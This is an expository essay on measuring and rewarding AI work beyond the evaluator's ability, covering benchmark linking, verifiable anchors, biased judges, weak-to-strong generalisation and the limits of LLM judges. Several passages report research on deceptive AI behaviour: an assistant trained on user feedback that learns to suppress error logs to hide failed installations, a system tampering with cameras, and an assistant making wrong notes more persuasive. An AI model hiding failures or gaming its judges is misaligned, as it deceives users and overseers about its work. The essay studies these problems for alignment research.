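Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middle model scores 95% on it and 27% on a hard one, and a new model scores 73% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, the middle model is 2.9 logits above the old one and the new model is 2.0 above the middle one. The new model is therefore 4.9 logits above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common.

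That total depends heavily on the middle model's 95%. If 3% of the easy benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that no model can get them marked correct, the middle model solved 98% of the sound questions. Its lead over the old model is then 3.8 logits instead of 2.9, and the new model moves up by the same amount. More models with middling scores on both benchmarks would make the link more reliable, but such models are scarce at the frontier because only the hardest benchmarks still separate the newest models.

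The index also reduces each model to one number. If a new model is much better at mathematics and no better at writing, how much its score rises depends on how many of the benchmarks it was tested on are mathematical. As with any such scale, the equal steps come from the assumed curve.

Running every model on every benchmark would strengthen the links, but it is expensive. Duan and colleagues estimated coding agents' scores on four benchmarks from a tenth of the tasks, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. The agents they tested came from the same pool as those used to estimate the task difficulties, so the result doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a much stronger agent.

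### Anchors above the best demonstration

All these methods need something attempted at both levels. For reward extrapolation, the upper level is behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, and the people who ranked the weak examples may not be able to rank it. An anchor there has to come from some other evidence of quality.

Physical outcomes are one source of anchor items. Anyone can count the unbroken cups after a run, however fast the robot moved. Brown and colleagues used Atari scores in the same way to check their fitted rewards on runs better than any demonstration. A developer could try a few fast runs, count the cups and add the results to the ranking. If the reward model has learned that speed is always good, a fast run that breaks many cups, ranked below a slow one, will contradict it. But the developer has to accept some broken cups, and some outcomes, such as the effects of a medical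 treatment, take years to appear.

Tasks with checkable answers are often safer and faster. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but a computer can check an answer instantly by multiplying them. Such tasks can also test a reward model at a high level of difficulty. Suppose that correct answers score on average 1.10 logits more than incorrect ones on easy problems, but only 0.10 more on hard problems. The developer can then tell, without asking a judge, that the reward model has largely stopped tracking correctness on the hard problems.

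Mathematical proofs take this furthest, because a computer can check every step of a proof that few people could have found. The models tested in *Sequent-Prover* already write arguments in a computer-checkable form. If a much stronger system proves a theorem that mathematicians have sought for decades, and a checking program accepts the proof, that result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so it doesn't have the ceiling that a human reader's judgment has.

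The check establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to read the formal statement, decide whether it expresses the problem they meant, and judge what the theorem is worth. If the system also proves a theorem that interests nobody, the program will accept both proofs without indicating which result matters more to mathematicians or engineers.

The verdict also does not cover how the system produced the work. The system might have taken the main idea from somebody's unpublished notes without giving credit. A reward based only on checked proofs would not reflect this, the resources used in the search, or anything else the system did along the way.

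A single proof is also a poor measure of how far apart systems are. If one system proves a theorem and all others fail, the result ranks that system above the rest but doesn't show by how much, just as the recording that never lost had no finite score. Measuring the gap requires problems that both weaker and stronger systems solve some of the time. The proof is still useful as a fixed reference for correctness, since a reward model that scores it below a flawed attempt is wrong about at least that proof.

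Most of what people want from a capable system, such as advice, an essay or a plan for a city, has no checker. This makes it hard to follow Moses's rule that anchors should represent the whole test, because the tasks that do have checkers are unrepresentative. A similar problem arises in converting scores between two American university entrance tests, the ACT and the SAT. Mathematics makes up a quarter of one combined score on the ACT and half of a combined score on the SAT. According to Moses, this is much of the reason the conversion table differs between men and women. A conversion worked out on mathematics and code may likewise be wrong for advice and essays, especially for systems trained mainly on problems with checkable answers.

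## Judging work better than the judge can do

No program exists to check advice, essays or city plans, so a person or another model has to judge them, even when the work is better than anything the judge could produce. How useful the judge's rankings are depends on which work the judge has seen and what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

Suppose an amateur chess player helps train a chess program by comparing examples of play. If the amateur compares only beginners' moves, the comparisons may all be right, but the program has to extrapolate to moves that no beginner plays. If two grandmasters play to the end, the amateur can see who gave checkmate, even without being able to play at that level. Recognising quality is easier here than producing it, so the comparison is sound however strong the players are. But if the amateur compares single moves by grandmasters, they may regularly prefer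 showy sacrifices to quiet moves whose purpose they don't see, which would make their comparisons wrong in a consistent direction.

A model may fail to apply what it learns from correct judgements to other cases, even when they are no harder. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built a small language model so that rewarding correct answers to questions with one label reduced its accuracy on identical questions with another label from 40% to zero.

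### Recognising good research

A reader can tell a gripping novel from a dull one without being able to write either. This is less clearly true of research, where an idea's value may take years to appear. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to set questions.

Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would do, they took scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These scores matched the benchmark's preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.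 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents, were near the 50% expected from guessing.

Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so these results can't rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts.

Some of the mistakes may be consistent. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, and guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

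A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve both. The labels also record what experts prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the production of ideas instead. AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the same field's 2026 papers. The agents fell well short, and had more trouble finding concrete approaches than the directions a field would take. This comparison can't detect taste better than the field's own, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. TASTE has the same limit, since a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose points wherever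 it disagreed with them.

### Why more data does not remove a consistent mistake

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and errs at random otherwise. The majority of 101 independent judgements is then right about 98% of the time. If the judge instead picks the worse answer 60% of the time because it is longer, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

A reward model learns the judge's mistake in the same way. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 logits, but the judge adds 1 logit to the other for its length. The worse answer wins 62% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to millions of them will score it 0.5 logits higher. Subtracting 1 logit for length would correct this, but the comparisons show only the combined effect of quality and length. An unbiased judge would produce the same win rate if the longer answer were 0.5 logits better.

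Asking for numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't help, because a biased judge gives biased scores. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a few scores to rankings, but they leave open how to collect scores that track true value closely enough.

Learning from people's actions raises the same difficulty. In a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. A perfect model of that table reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of those mistakes to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should drop. Ordinary machine learning can't supply one, because it trains models to predict behaviour accurately, including the mistakes. Christiano thinks simple assumptions about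 errors are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this argument formal. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Consider again the person with the joystick who always swings wide around the table. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

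- The person likes wide swings and plans well.
- The person dislikes wide swings and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing in particular and swings wide regardless.

In general, any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whichever policy the learner picks, under at least one of these rewards its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations can't be rejected for being too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The explanation that the person likes everything they do can be shorter than the sensible one, because it needs no separate description of the person's biases. This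 conclusion depends on the programming language, and they argue for it only in languages they consider reasonable.

The learner therefore needs assumptions that observation can't provide, for example, that people don't want to drop cups. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

Collecting opinions from several judges leaves a similar gap. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, 2026) fitted Rasch-type models to labels from crowd workers, treating the workers as test takers and the labelling tasks as test items with unknown correct answers. On most of six data sets, the estimated traits of workers and items correlated highly with estimates from models fitted using the correct answers.

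However, in the simplest versions with two possible labels, reversing every correct answer and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of each label unchanged. A worker of ability 2 gives the correct label to an item of difficulty 1 73% of the time. After the reversal, the worker has ability −2, the item has difficulty −1, and the new "correct" label has a 27% chance, so the label that was correct before still has a 73% chance. Wullschleger and colleagues start the fit from the majority vote, which favours the right version if the majority is usually right and the reversed one if the majority is usually wrong.

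### A user who sees only the log

A capable judge can make consistent mistakes simply because part of the work is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user reads only the log. Installing graphics drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers, earns another 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can suppress error messages, but it loses a further r points if it does so to hide a failure.

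If the CUDA installation fails and the assistant hides the messages, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. Suppose r is 1 and the user considers the two explanations equally likely. The true returns are −5 for the hidden failure and 1 for stopping, so the user values this log at −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so the hidden failure looks better to the user even though it is worse.

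If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average returns are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True return | Return as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the user's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. More data can't correct this, because even with unlimited comparisons the learner recovers the right-hand column, up to a constant.

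The assistant does better by hiding errors as long as the user's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure, is below 5/(5 + r), or 83% here. A user who puts it at 90% values the short log at −4.4, and the assistant learns to show its errors. But suspicion can also do harm, for example if CUDA works only one time in ten and the best course is to stop after the drivers. The suspicious user treats the short log as a likely cover-up, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly, with an average return of −2.5 instead of 1.

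Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. They prove that, if each situation always produces the same observation, the first policy either makes the judge overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or gives up some real return so that the judge underestimates it less (overjustification). Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

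A learner that knows what the user believes on seeing each log can correct for those beliefs. In four simulated tests, the ordinary method never found the best action, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck. Even if the learner knows the user's beliefs exactly, it can't determine some values, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The user's choices therefore determine only an average of the values of these two cases, and a reward with a huge bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed can fit every choice.

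*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a larger version of the problem. Suppose a system predicts what cameras will show and looks for actions that lead to good pictures. It may tamper with the cameras, or take some other action that looks good on camera but is catastrophic.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise systems far beyond them in every respect. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed a substitute called weak-to-strong generalisation, with a small model in place of the people. The small model, the teacher, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels to show what was possible. The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

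(student − teacher) / (correctly trained copy − teacher)

If the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

A student can surpass its teacher if the labels draw out abilities it already has, as delta learning seems to do, and if it fails to learn the teacher's random mistakes. But it can learn consistent mistakes as easily as anything else. Burns and colleagues also took the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data from the same source, whereas a person judging a superhuman system would face work that is unfamiliar as well as difficult.

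Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its teacher. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one, starting with examples they all agree on. In most cases, the student gave the best teacher the most weight, without any correct labels to identify it.

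Jeon and colleagues ran one test in which teachers trained on comparisons of helpfulness had to label comparisons of harmlessness. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved preference alignment by 33% over the best alternative. But teachers that all make the same mistake will also agree with each other, so a student that starts from the examples they agree on may learn that mistake first.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to reward models. They used three collections of human judgements about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of one collection and labelled the other half for a student with 8 billion. They then tested the teacher and the student on held-out pairs from that collection and on the other two collections in the same category, which had different prompts,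 answers and annotators.

They compared several training methods. Plain training uses the teacher's labels as they are. SEAM has the stronger model write reasons, based on stated principles, before the weaker one chooses the label. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student if its internal representations move far from what they were before training. The table shows three of their results as the student's lead over its teacher in percentage points.

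| Student and method | Trained on | Lead on the same collection | Lead on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | 0.52 on RAIL |
| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, 6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful, 4.69 on UltraFeedback |

ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, but as the last row shows, it could still leave a student behind its teacher. Another method, which encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions, closed 1,537.5% of the gap on the collection it was trained on, but fell slightly behind its teacher on a different one. The percentage is so large because correct labels would have improved on the teacher by very little, so a small gain was divided by a very small gap.

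The collections differ in style and source, and Le and colleagues did not arrange them by difficulty. A student that transfers well between them may still fail on answers that no annotator could assess. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, where they ask whether a judge remains usable as newer models appear. They call this future-proofing.

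### How many true labels a judge can save

If a judge's mistakes are consistent, experts can measure them by labelling a sample of the work. A few expensive expert labels might then make a large number of the judge's cheaper judgements usable. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much this can reduce the number of expert labels needed when the judge is no better than the model it judges.

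Without correction, such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Because each question has only two possible answers, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. If we mark the models against the judge's answers, A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong. B scores only 85, because it disagrees with the judge on the 15 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models get right everything the judge does.

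Real models overlap less neatly. Although Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate as a judge, its verdicts considerably changed the order of ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but did not reverse it. Even a judge that agrees with the correct verdict in 95% of cases can misstate a model's score by 5 points in either direction, so it can reliably order only models that differ by more than 10 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so ordering them reliably would require agreement above 99%.

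A standard correction estimates the judge's bias from a sample. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. An expert also marks a random 200 of them and passes 60%, while the judge passes 70% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is ten points too high on the sample, so the corrected score for all 10,000 is 60%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, then half of all the model's answers must be good.

 

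Either correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which answers are bad. A quarter of the answers this second judge passes are bad, and a policy trained on its verdicts would still be rewarded for them.

The saving from any such correction depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if experts label a random sample, no unbiased method can make n true labels worth more than

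n / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Using the judge, however many verdicts it supplies, can then at most halve the number of true labels needed for the same precision.

To see why the limit is so low, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of both its good and its bad answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects 9 of the 90 good ones and 9 of the 10 bad ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39, so 1,000 true labels are worth at most about 1,640.

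In tests on MMLU and chatbot conversations, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes or no helped somewhat, but the factor still stayed below two when the judged model was stronger. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the limit to four. Savings can therefore be large where judging is much easier than doing, as with the amateur who only has to recognise checkmate. Dorner and colleagues add that the limit applies equally to crowd workers.

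### Help for the judge

People can also try to improve the judge by providing an assistant, splitting the work into parts or having two AI systems argue. Such help may let the judge tell apart answers that used to look equally good, or it may make the judge more confident without improving their judgment.

Average accuracy doesn't always distinguish the two. Suppose unaided judges pick the right answer 60% of the time, and an assistant gives them notes that favour the right answer in 80% of cases. The judges choose correctly 90% of the time when the notes are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, so their accuracy rises to 76%. But they would have reached 80% by accepting every note, so their scrutiny didn't help. If training then rewards the assistant for notes that judges accept, it can raise its reward by making its wrong notes more persuasive. A better test uses problems with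 known answers and measures how often judges reject wrong notes.

In SEAM, a form of assisted judging, the stronger model's reasons coincided with large gains on unfamiliar collections but a loss of almost 16 points on the familiar one. Perhaps the reasons replaced the preferences of that collection's annotators with more general principles. Whether that counts as better judgement depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to learn.

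Of these studies, TASTE comes closest to a debate, although the people who argued were also the judges. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers from the other discussion pair, so the rise can't come only from two people persuading each other. Some disagreements disappeared because one person had misread a proposal, and correcting that mistake is a real improvement in judgement. The filter only removes the harder cases and doesn't improve anyone's judgement. A mistake shared by most researchers in the field would also remain after discussion and count as agreement.

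Splitting a task lets a judge assess better work than they otherwise could, provided they can judge each part and the parts together settle the question. A long proof is a good candidate, because it is correct if every step is. Errors still accumulate, though, so a judge who is right about each of 20 steps 95% of the time, independently, is right about all of them only 36% of the time. A city plan is harder to split, because a sensible road layout and a sensible housing plan can together produce terrible traffic, which checking only one of them would not reveal.

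In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. For the software installation, one system could point out that the other had suppressed the error messages, and the user could confirm this by reading the command. The user would then have information that the log left out. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest letting people question the system about the facts that matter to them, but note that this requires a way to find out what the system has actually learned about the world.

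Debate helps less when the judge can't evaluate the deciding point. If two systems disagree about a chess sacrifice, the amateur can follow a line that ends in checkmate three moves later. But if they disagree about whether the sacrifice leads to a slightly better position after twenty moves, the amateur has to go by which system sounds more convincing.
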